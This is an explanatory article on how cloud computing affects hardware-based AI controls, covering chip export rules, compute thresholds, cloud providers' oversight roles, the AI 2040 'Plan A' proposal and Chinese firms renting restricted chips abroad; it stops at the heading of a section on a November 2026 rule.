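# Cloud computing in place of local GPUs, and what it means for hardware-based AI controls

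## Local GPUs, cloud computing and hardware-based AI controls

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Companies first sold GPUs to draw pictures on computer screens, and most home and office computers contain one in some form. The same kind of chip now trains and runs nearly all advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that want to slow, steer or monitor AI development have therefore focused on who may buy these chips, where they are located and what they compute. Cloud computing complicates these efforts because it lets people use chips remotely without owning them. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether this makes chip rules easier or harder to enforce.

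### One chip for graphics and for AI

Graphics and AI both rely mainly on multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. A video game stores a chair as thousands of points, each with three coordinates. When the player turns around, the GPU multiplies every point by a small table that describes the turn, and the results give the chair's new position on the screen. An AI model is a set of far larger tables, whose entries are called weights. To answer a question, the chip converts it into rows of numbers, multiplies them by the first table, alters the result slightly, multiplies that by the next table, and so on through the last table. Training repeats this process over enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly each time.

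In both cases the basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Each point on the chair can be calculated independently of the others, as can most entries in a table of results, so thousands of small circuits can work at the same time. A computer's central processor, which handles long sequences of varied instructions, is much slower at this work.

Chipmakers nevertheless sell two kinds of product. A consumer GPU goes into a personal computer, mainly for games and creative work, and costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. An AI chip goes into a datacenter. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that policy documents still use as a yardstick. It has no socket for a monitor, but it has a large amount of very fast memory beside the processor and high-speed links to other chips. The links matter because developers train a leading model by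 splitting one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, and other estimates are closer to $30,000.

Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its best datacenter chips, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank IAPS, treats gaming GPUs as possible substitutes in China, where US rules block the sale of many datacenter chips.

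### Three ways to compute remotely

Someone without a powerful chip can rent raw computing capacity, use a finished program on somebody else's server, or stream the display from a remote machine. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard definitions of the first two.

Renting raw computing capacity is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processors, storage and a network connection, and the customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software" on them, including the operating system. An AI developer might choose a machine with eight H100s, log in from a cheap laptop, load code and data, train a model for a week and then stop paying. The provider keeps the physical chips, but the customer controls nearly everything they do during that week.

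With software as a service, the customer uses an application that the provider wrote and runs, often through a web browser. Examples include a design tool in a browser tab and a photo editor that sends a picture to a server to have its background removed. The customer can change only some settings. Mell and Grance also describe an intermediate arrangement, platform as a service, in which customers run their own programs using languages and tools that the provider supports. For questions about AI, platform as a service belongs with raw capacity because the program is the customer's.

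Their scheme has no separate category for streaming. In streaming, a remote machine runs the program and sends its screen image over the network as compressed video, while the user's device sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The user's device only has to play video. Cloud gaming and remote workstations for engineers and architects both work this way, but they differ greatly in what users can run. A gaming service typically offers only a catalogue of games. A remote workstation is usually a complete computer on which the customer can install anything, including software for training AI, and in that case it is rented raw computing capacity with video streaming added.

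The effect of cloud computing on AI controls depends on whether customers can run their own code. If they can, a datacenter GPU can do anything for them that a local one could, but if they can only use a finished program, the GPU does only the tasks the provider wrote that program to do. A policy that moved designers from their own graphics cards to browser tools would therefore take away their general-purpose AI hardware. Moving them to rented cloud workstations would leave them with such hardware, quite possibly better than they could afford to buy.

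### Controls that work through chips

In AI policy, "compute" means computing power treated as a resource. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop someone from getting them, which is hard to do with data or algorithms because they can be copied. The number of chips and their speeds are easy to quantify. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

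A hardware-based control is any rule or device that governs AI through chips. The main ones are these:

- Export licenses: a seller needs government permission before shipping certain chips to certain countries or customers.
- Chip registration: makers, buyers and resellers tell an authority which AI chips they hold, so that it knows where the chips are.
- Datacenter inspection: officials visit the building, count the chips and check what they are computing.
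- Location checks: the chip, or a device attached to it, sends evidence of where it is, so that an owner cannot quietly move it abroad.
- Limits built into chips: circuits or firmware restrict what the chip can do, for example how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed.
- Training-compute thresholds: a law attaches duties, or a ban, to any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.

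Some of these controls are already in force. The United States has licensed exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above a compute threshold. Limits built into chips are mostly still research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a training run used without exposing the developer's secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates from experts, who disagreed on whether such mechanisms would work between rival states. The most optimistic expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

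Some proposals combine most of these controls. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends a course it calls Plan A. As Alexander summarizes it, chip factories, large buyers and datacenters would register and accept inspection, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them from running. Another proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

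Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Total processing performance (TPP) describes a chip's speed. It is the unit in US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

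TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it keeps the measure fair, since a chip can usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and if the score differs by bit length, the highest one counts.

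The central threshold in the rule is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800), or with 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which makes its TPP about 15,800. Chips below 4,800 can still fall under the rule if they pack enough performance into a small area. This provision stops manufacturers from selling several smaller chips in place of one large one.

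Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed on 16-bit numbers would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and real training runs never reach that speed. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored chips would therefore be a serious practical obstacle to the runs they would ban. It would be a much weaker obstacle to the smaller runs that would only need approval, because the same sixteen chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

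US export law is less strict on consumer GPUs than on datacenter chips, and the distinction depends partly on how the maker markets the chip. Under the text the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, the TPP limits do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for datacenters. A faster chip that meets the same condition may qualify for an exception to the license requirement. Exporters who use the notification procedure for that exception must submit a data sheet or similar document showing whether the maker designed or marketed the product for datacenters or for consumers, according to the Bureau's page *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*.

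### The argument and the objection

The idea that cloud computing could help with AI controls starts from the people who own GPUs for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. It runs in four steps:

1. Many people and firms need a powerful local GPU for ordinary work and leisure, such as image editing, engineering design and games.
2. Any restriction on GPUs therefore hurts a large number of people who pose no risk, which makes it costly and unpopular.
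3. Remote services could do the same work in datacenters, so that these people would no longer need a powerful chip of their own.
4. Restricting powerful chips would then cost less, and most of the remaining use would take place in a small number of buildings where an authority could watch it.

The claim that restricting consumer GPUs would currently be burdensome is well supported. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that such limits would probably not justify the administrative burden and harm to trade. Governments could hardly recall the cards people already own, so malicious users would still have a supply even if new sales were restricted. Heim and colleagues likewise advise governments to exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from their rules.

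Some people also advocate moving small owners' chips into datacenters, though they mean AI chips, not gaming cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives for universities and start-ups that place their few chips in large datacenters, and cheap shared computing facilities so that such institutions need not own chips. Extending this to households would go further, and the plans for an international agreement described above do not currently call for it. Plan A comes closest. Alexander reports that if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, the plan would consider tradable limits on output, or a redesign of consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

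A restriction on holding chips does not by itself restrict using them. Someone who may not buy an H100 can rent one by the hour, perhaps from a company in another country, and run the same code on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises this objection to location checks and shipment tracking in particular, because a developer can rent datacenter capacity in another jurisdiction while every chip stays at its recorded location. In November 2026, US officials wrote a new license rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions through datacenters in third countries.

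The objection is strongest for rented raw computing capacity and weakest for finished programs. Nobody can train a language model with a photo editor that runs in a browser. But a cloud industry that serves engineers, film studios and scientists will also rent out raw capacity, because many of those customers need to run their own code.

Three positions follow from this. The first is that datacenters make oversight easier, because they are few, large and visible, and providers can meter their customers and cut them off. The second is that remote access defeats chip controls, because most existing rules govern possession of chips, and remote customers can use a chip without possessing it. The third, which rests partly on values that measurement can't settle, is that powerful hardware should stay in private hands because concentrating computing in a few companies' buildings is dangerous regardless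 of its effect on enforcement.

Much of the disagreement, though, depends on three questions of fact:

- Can remote services replace local GPUs? If designers and players find them too slow, too expensive or too unreliable, restricting local chips stays as costly as it is today.
- How much AI work can people do on hardware that stays local? If the answer is very little, governments have small reason to touch home computers in the first place. If it is a great deal, watching datacenters will miss much of what matters.
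- Can a cloud provider tell what its customers are computing? A provider that cannot distinguish a film studio's rendering job from the training of a forbidden model has the chips under its roof and not much oversight of them.

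## The case that datacenters make oversight easier

A government that wants to know who is building dangerous AI could track data, algorithms, researchers or chips. Supporters of this position choose chips, because nobody can copy a chip and send it by email. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs on the four properties introduced above. It rates compute high on all four. It rates algorithms low on how easily outsiders can detect them and how easily their holder can keep others from using them, and medium on the other two.

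Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call readers' suspicion about this "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper.

### Chips in a datacenter and chips at home

The four properties belong to AI chips in general, but most of them are much stronger in a datacenter. Electricity use is the clearest example. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and networking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and held hardware worth some $7 billion. A gaming computer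 draws perhaps half a kilowatt, less than a kettle, and nobody could tell from its electricity bill whether its owner is playing a game or training a model.

A large datacenter is hard to build in secret because the developer has to apply for a power supply of, say, 300 megawatts and for permission to put up a building the size of several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 datacenters above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for one inspectorate to visit them all. They acknowledge that an operator might hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. They also acknowledge that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside it. Most datacenters also host work unrelated to AI, so the owner would have to separate the AI work from the rest and report the result.

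Datacenters also make it simpler to exclude people. Whoever holds a chip decides who uses it, and can disconnect it from the network if necessary. One datacenter operator may hold tens of thousands of chips, and a government that compels that operator can cut off any of its customers. Someone with a GPU at home is both its holder and its user, so a government would have to seize the card.

Datacenters also make computing power easier to count. A cloud company has to measure what its customers use to bill them, while nobody meters a home GPU. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, its location, and its division between training models and running them among the things that states could verify now or in the near future. Private researchers can already estimate some of this from outside. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing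 power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of that five leading developers use. Epoch AI calls such estimates for individual developers more tentative than its usual data, so a regulator would still want the operators' own records.

The fourth property, concentrated supply, distinguishes datacenters from desktops less clearly. Nvidia designs both gaming cards and AI chips, TSMC makes both, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. A control at the factory could therefore apply to either product. The difference comes later in the supply chain, where a few large firms dominate cloud computing while millions of people buy graphics cards in shops. Datacenter AI chips are also rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced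 in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them would leave nearly all computing unaffected.

### What a cloud provider could do

If the chips are in a provider's building, the provider can do some of the regulator's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers and compares these providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break the rules.

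The first advantage is security. A provider guards the building, keeps the chips' firmware up to date and isolates customers from one another to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Heim and colleagues judge that current measures are good enough against opportunists, provided customers secure their own side, but not necessarily against well-funded, patient attackers.

As a record keeper, a provider stores each customer's name and compute use. If an AI system later causes serious harm, investigators can use these records to find out who trained it and where. Providers already collect most of this information for billing, which is why the authors call the role "highly feasible".

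Verification takes more effort. Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider compares that account with how the chips were used and flags a mismatch. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognize large training runs and estimate their size without reading anyone's code. To confirm what data went into a model, or which safety tests the developer ran, providers would need to look at the code and data directly.

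Cloud providers can enforce rules because they control the chips. A provider can refuse to start a very large run until the customer shows that it has notified the government, slow the work down, or close the account. Providers already close accounts routinely, but they cannot yet stop one particular model and let the customer's other work continue unless they look at what the customer is running.

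The scheme has to cover companies that own their datacenters, since most leading developers either run their own or have close ties to a firm that does. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that a large technology company could not avoid them by saying it has no customers. Self-checking is still a weak point, because a company has less reason to find its own violations than a customer's. Developers could also split a training run between several providers or move to a country with laxer rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme needs common reporting standards and wide international adoption. Their worked example also relied on a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

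### A sold chip and a rented one

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan (2023) made the most direct argument for preferring rental to sale. They asked what a government can still control after a rental and after a sale.

| What the government wants to control | After selling a chip | While renting one out |
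|---|---|---|
| Which country has access | The first destination only; the buyer may pass the chip on | The provider can refuse customers by location, if it checks who the end users are |
| Who uses it | The first buyer only | The provider can keep checking identities and shut out anyone who fails |
| What they use it for | Nothing | The provider sees how much compute a customer uses, which indicates the scale of the project |
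| A later change of policy | Nothing; the chip keeps working | The provider can limit or stop access at any time |

Suppose an American firm sells a thousand AI chips to a university abroad, and the university gives them to a weapons laboratory. The US government can punish the university, but the laboratory can keep using the chips for years. If the university had rented them instead, the provider could have cut off access the same day. Rental also lets a government treat small and large amounts of computing differently. Renting a few chips gives a foreign developer little that it lacks at home, but a few exported chips can be combined with many others in one cluster.

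When Heim and Egan wrote, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not legally buy. Heim and Egan knew this but still advised against a general ban because they feared it would drive customers to less regulated countries and speed up China's efforts to build its own chips. They preferred to let most customers rent, require providers to identify anyone renting very large amounts of computing power, and deny such amounts to organizations on the US government's list of restricted foreign entities. If new models proved dangerous, Washington could tighten the rules quickly.

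This argument is stronger for chips than for the models people train on them. A provider that closes an account gets its computing capacity back, but a customer who has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps the model. The provider therefore has to recognize the training run in time to cut it off before it finishes. The advantages Heim and Egan describe also depend on a cooperative provider, and one that no friendly government can reach offers none of them. Heim and Egan also note that research on controls built into chips might one day give sellers some of the same powers.

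### Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, the fullest current design that relies on datacenters in this way. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

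In the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of new chips by telling the few designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, with auditors from both sides on site. Then they find the existing chips, most of which are in enormous datacenters, and trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia. Finally, they move the chips into licensed datacenters, called whitesites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's machines.

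Scott Alexander, who writes the Astral Codex Ten blog, lists further duties in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, beyond the registration, inspections and off switch described earlier. Large buyers, such as Google, would need permission to resell their chips, and datacenters would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Operators of datacenters that train AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Cruder off switches would be enough until the software that halts the chips is ready.

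The scenario's authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 20 million H100s' worth of AI computing, the remaining 1.5% is equivalent to 300,000 H100s, which would use more electricity than Colossus did in March 2025. Neither country owns the whole world's stock, and a country that cheated would have to scatter its chips or hide a very large power supply, but the missing chips could still support a serious secret project. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason they want the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

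Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Astral Codex Ten explains that once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, counting big datacenters can no longer show that nobody is training one. Plan A's inspection system will therefore work only for a limited time, even if everyone complies. The same limit applies to every scheme in this section, because they all rely on monitoring large concentrations of chips.

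### What the rules would cost

Many readers called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, replied that governments regulate many dull things this strictly. He mainly compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, the factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs must register and submit to inspections, pharmacies must also guard their stock, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. Even so, a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Alexander concedes that the system greatly annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes severe shortages, but most people who do not make or take these drugs never notice it. Chip factories should be easier to supervise, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

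He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. He also guesses that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how irritating its regulation is. These numbers are rough. His own estimate was 40th to 75th, that of a chip expert he asked was 20th to 95th, and that of the AI model Claude Fable was 60th to 97th. He lists two other drawbacks, a ban on training new open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware.

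Alexander also points out that the US government imposed several similar duties in January 2026 and that hardly anyone objected. Chipmakers had to identify their customers, vouch for physical security further down the supply chain, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. But these duties came with a policy of selling certain chips to China, so they are a limited precedent for a system covering every large datacenter.

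The comparison with medicines works well for factories, wholesalers and paperwork. It works less well for the off switch, because no drug law lets a foreign rival close America's pharmacies. It also doesn't address the civil-liberties objection, which concerns what inspectors might learn about the people whose work runs in the datacenters.

### Watching datacenters and moving people into them

Most of the authors above think that datacenters are easier to watch than scattered chips, but not that people with a powerful GPU at home should therefore do their work in a datacenter.

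Sastry and colleagues defend the exemption for small-scale and non-AI computing on the grounds that the activity they worry about is expensive. The 2023 executive order concerned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and they say that renting enough compute for one would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions, $5.60 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its rated speed, give about $500 million. Households spend far less than either figure. Heim and colleagues, in their paper on cloud providers, also limit their scheme to customers who use enough compute to build or run the most advanced models, and they exclude finished software services. Heim and Egan write only about export-controlled AI chips and say that other cloud use, probably the majority, is of no significant concern.

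Plan A and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues go further. They would move privately held AI chips into monitored buildings but let designers keep their graphics cards.

Datacenters are easy to watch because the largest training runs need them and few customers buy computing on that scale. This gives little support to the view that moving local work into datacenters would make oversight easier. If an architect's rendering moved into the same building, a regulator would learn nothing new about those few customers, and the provider would have more innocent work to tell apart from AI training. The move would help only if home GPUs could themselves be used to build dangerous AI, or if they made it easier for people to hide that they were collecting chips for that purpose.

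Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental reason why a determined group could not train models on many linked gaming GPUs, at some loss of performance, and they expect risky capabilities to come within reach of hardware that the rules don't cover. Some specialized models already need little compute. Heim and colleagues write in the paper's summary that AlphaFold 2, which beat earlier methods at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large, governable computers to prepare defenses in advance, and do not propose extending the controls to everyone's computer.

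### Objections to Plan A's chip rules

Some critics accept that datacenters are visible but doubt that two rival governments could make much use of this. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the checking would always require trust. Each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also doubts the scenario's timetable, which goes from prototypes to near-complete worldwide accounting in about three years. According to the scenario's own assessment, work on physical inspection and other essential parts has not started or is behind schedule. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology is one or two years away. Even if he is right, governments would have to install it in every large datacenter in the world.

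Friedman reports that Plan A gives individual estimates of 3 to 15% for the probability that the plan happens, and about a 48% chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. He still calls large datacenters, chip production and power supplies more observable than ordinary software development, and he would start with narrow steps such as limited inspections and crisis hotlines.

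Another objection concerns the power to halt chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that Plan A lets each country cripple the other's computing, but only by losing its own, and has no procedure for deciding what is forbidden. In one episode of the scenario, the Chinese and American leaders settle a dispute over a new training method by shouting and bargaining. Nuclear deterrence at least has a clear trigger, since radar can detect a missile launch, while the warning under Plan A would come from experts who often disagree. Friedman adds that computers that an enemy can easily disable invite a first strike.

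One of Plan A's authors replied to the essay in the comments below it. He wrote that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to specify and would gladly adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one. He thought that openness about research, together with the mutual threat, was still better than having neither. This is a fair answer to whether Plan A improves on the present situation, but it doesn't address the essay's narrower point that governments may refuse to sign an agreement that leaves the procedure open.

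The essay also questions whether China needs a deal, since it may catch up on its own. The same author conceded that this would seriously weaken the case for China to join, and added that it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, objected that Plan A amounts to central planning. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* grants that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects it to go badly. It replies that the plan uses markets where it can, for instance by letting companies trade a capped number of permits. It also says that full publication of AI research, one of the plan's most disputed parts, is not essential.

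A more technical objection came from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who argued that researchers who talk freely will probably find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that inspecting datacenters would then achieve nothing. Defenders pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90% of that progress depends on large-scale computing. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers a similar worry about secret projects by saying that sudden breakthroughs which work with far less compute have been rare. The record favors the defenders, but the plan has to hold for more than a decade, and one such breakthrough would defeat it.

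The researcher Tom Davidson raised what may be the most awkward problem for the chip rules. Plan A lets the world keep building datacenters while it restricts what people do in them. If the agreement broke down, its members could turn all that extra computing to the forbidden research at once. He calls this "dry tinder", and the odds of serious trouble within ten years are even. *Additional research for Plan A* replies that a different version of the plan could hold AI back mainly by limiting the supply of compute instead of restricting algorithms, and suggests that this version would also be easier to enforce.

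## The case that remote access defeats chip controls, and the legal response

A government can use a datacenter for oversight only if the company that runs it answers to that government. Until November 2026, the United States had almost no rules requiring foreign datacenter operators to find out who was renting American chips. A seller needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai could rent the same chips in Jakarta or Tokyo without one. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored a bill on the subject, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls.

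### Where a chip is and who is using it

Suppose an Indonesian company buys a thousand AI chips, installs them near Jakarta, and gives remote access to engineers in Shanghai whose employer could not lawfully have bought the chips. The export license, if the sale needs one, names the Indonesian buyer. A chip register lists the Indonesian owner, and a location check places the chips near Jakarta. These records are all correct, but they don't show who decides what the chips compute.

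Distance from the chips does little to hinder AI training. The chips exchange results constantly, but over short cables inside the building, so the customer only has to send in code and data and retrieve the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can carry in under five hours.

Some controls still work on a remote customer. A circuit that limits how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips slows down the renter as much as the owner, and an off switch stops both. A legal limit on the size of training runs can apply to a developer wherever its chips are, although the authority has to learn about the run, most likely from the provider. Remote access defeats export licenses, registration and location checks because they depend on possession of the chip. US policy towards China has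 relied mainly on export licenses.

Renting chips cannot replace owning them for every purpose. Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need local chips. He considers rented chips more than sufficient for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial AI. A nuclear weapons laboratory would presumably hesitate to run its simulations on a foreign company's computers, but a commercial AI developer has less reason to worry, and its government can later put the finished model to military use.

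### Chinese companies that rent abroad

The best-documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a datacenter in Indonesia. According to Tan's account of that report, the company was training AI systems for finance and science. US rules would have stopped Nvidia from shipping those chips to Shanghai, but they did not stop INF Tech from renting access to them.

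Larger Chinese companies have done the same. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian datacenters to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

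Sometimes a customer uses chips that another company operates. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a datacenter in Johor, Malaysia. In such an arrangement, an official who knows who owns the building and who operates the chips may still not know whose model the chips are training.

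Unlike smuggled chips, the chips in these rental cases stayed where their owners had declared them, and Tan describes the arrangements as "perfectly legal" under the law at the time. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. If they did, someone broke the shipping rules, and a working location check could have detected the violation.

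Most of this evidence comes from journalists. Nobody has published a full count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the available figures suggest a large business. Tan reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI facilities in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have already reserved much of the region's computing power on contracts of five to seven years.

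### The case for letting them rent

Some people who knew about these rentals still thought the United States should allow them. They argued partly, as Heim and Egan did in preferring rental to sale, that a provider can cut off a customer but a seller cannot take back a chip. Tan adds several arguments specific to China.

One argument for allowing remote access is that US agencies may be able to see the progress of a Chinese developer that trains its models on an American cloud. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. The argument is much weaker for the cases that reporters have found, which involve datacenters in third countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer these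 datacenters because the US government has less power to collect intelligence there.

Another argument for allowing rentals is that the United States can then threaten to end them. It could cut off access quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous, but only once, and China would then have stronger reasons to build its own chips. Supporters of controls say that as long as Chinese companies can rent the best chips, Beijing has less reason to make concessions in return for permission to buy slightly worse ones. Customers would also keep every model they finished before a cutoff.

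China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, including those in American weapons. The two governments later suspended these measures for a year.

Nvidia argues on commercial grounds that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of controls answer that the same access helps Chinese companies catch up with American AI developers and then compete with them for customers worldwide.

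Finally, Tan reports the argument that individual renters are too small to matter, using INF Tech as the example. Tan says 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company would need to train a new one. The arithmetic does not support this. Nvidia rates a B200 at roughly 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, 2,300 chips would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked set its main threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, which would take INF Tech's cluster about eighteen months. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with competitors, but the cluster is too small by one order of magnitude at most. Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform the same number of operations in under three months.

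### How US law left renting open

The legal gap is older than the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the agency also held that no export took place when a foreigner used a program on an American server without being able to download it.

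The first broad controls on AI chips for China came in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by citing China's military modernization, including work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and its surveillance of Chinese citizens. All of these use computing power, and a rented chip supplies the same computing power as an owned one. But the controls applied to shipments, and the 2009 and 2014 advice still stood.

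BIS could have closed much of the gap without a new law. Tan points out that the agency could have attached conditions to exports of chips to foreign datacenters, including on who could rent them, but chose not to. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have taken limited steps on cloud access as part of a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

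Congress tried a more direct approach. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026, which had not become law when Tan wrote in May. The revised bill would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, require providers, including those inside the United States, to check their customers, and punish those that did not.

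Meanwhile, policy on selling chips had loosened. In a rule published in January, BIS (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China and began reviewing them case by case, with conditions that covered remote users. The change applied to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy an H200 but still find it easier to rent a better chip in Malaysia.

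### The November 2026 rule

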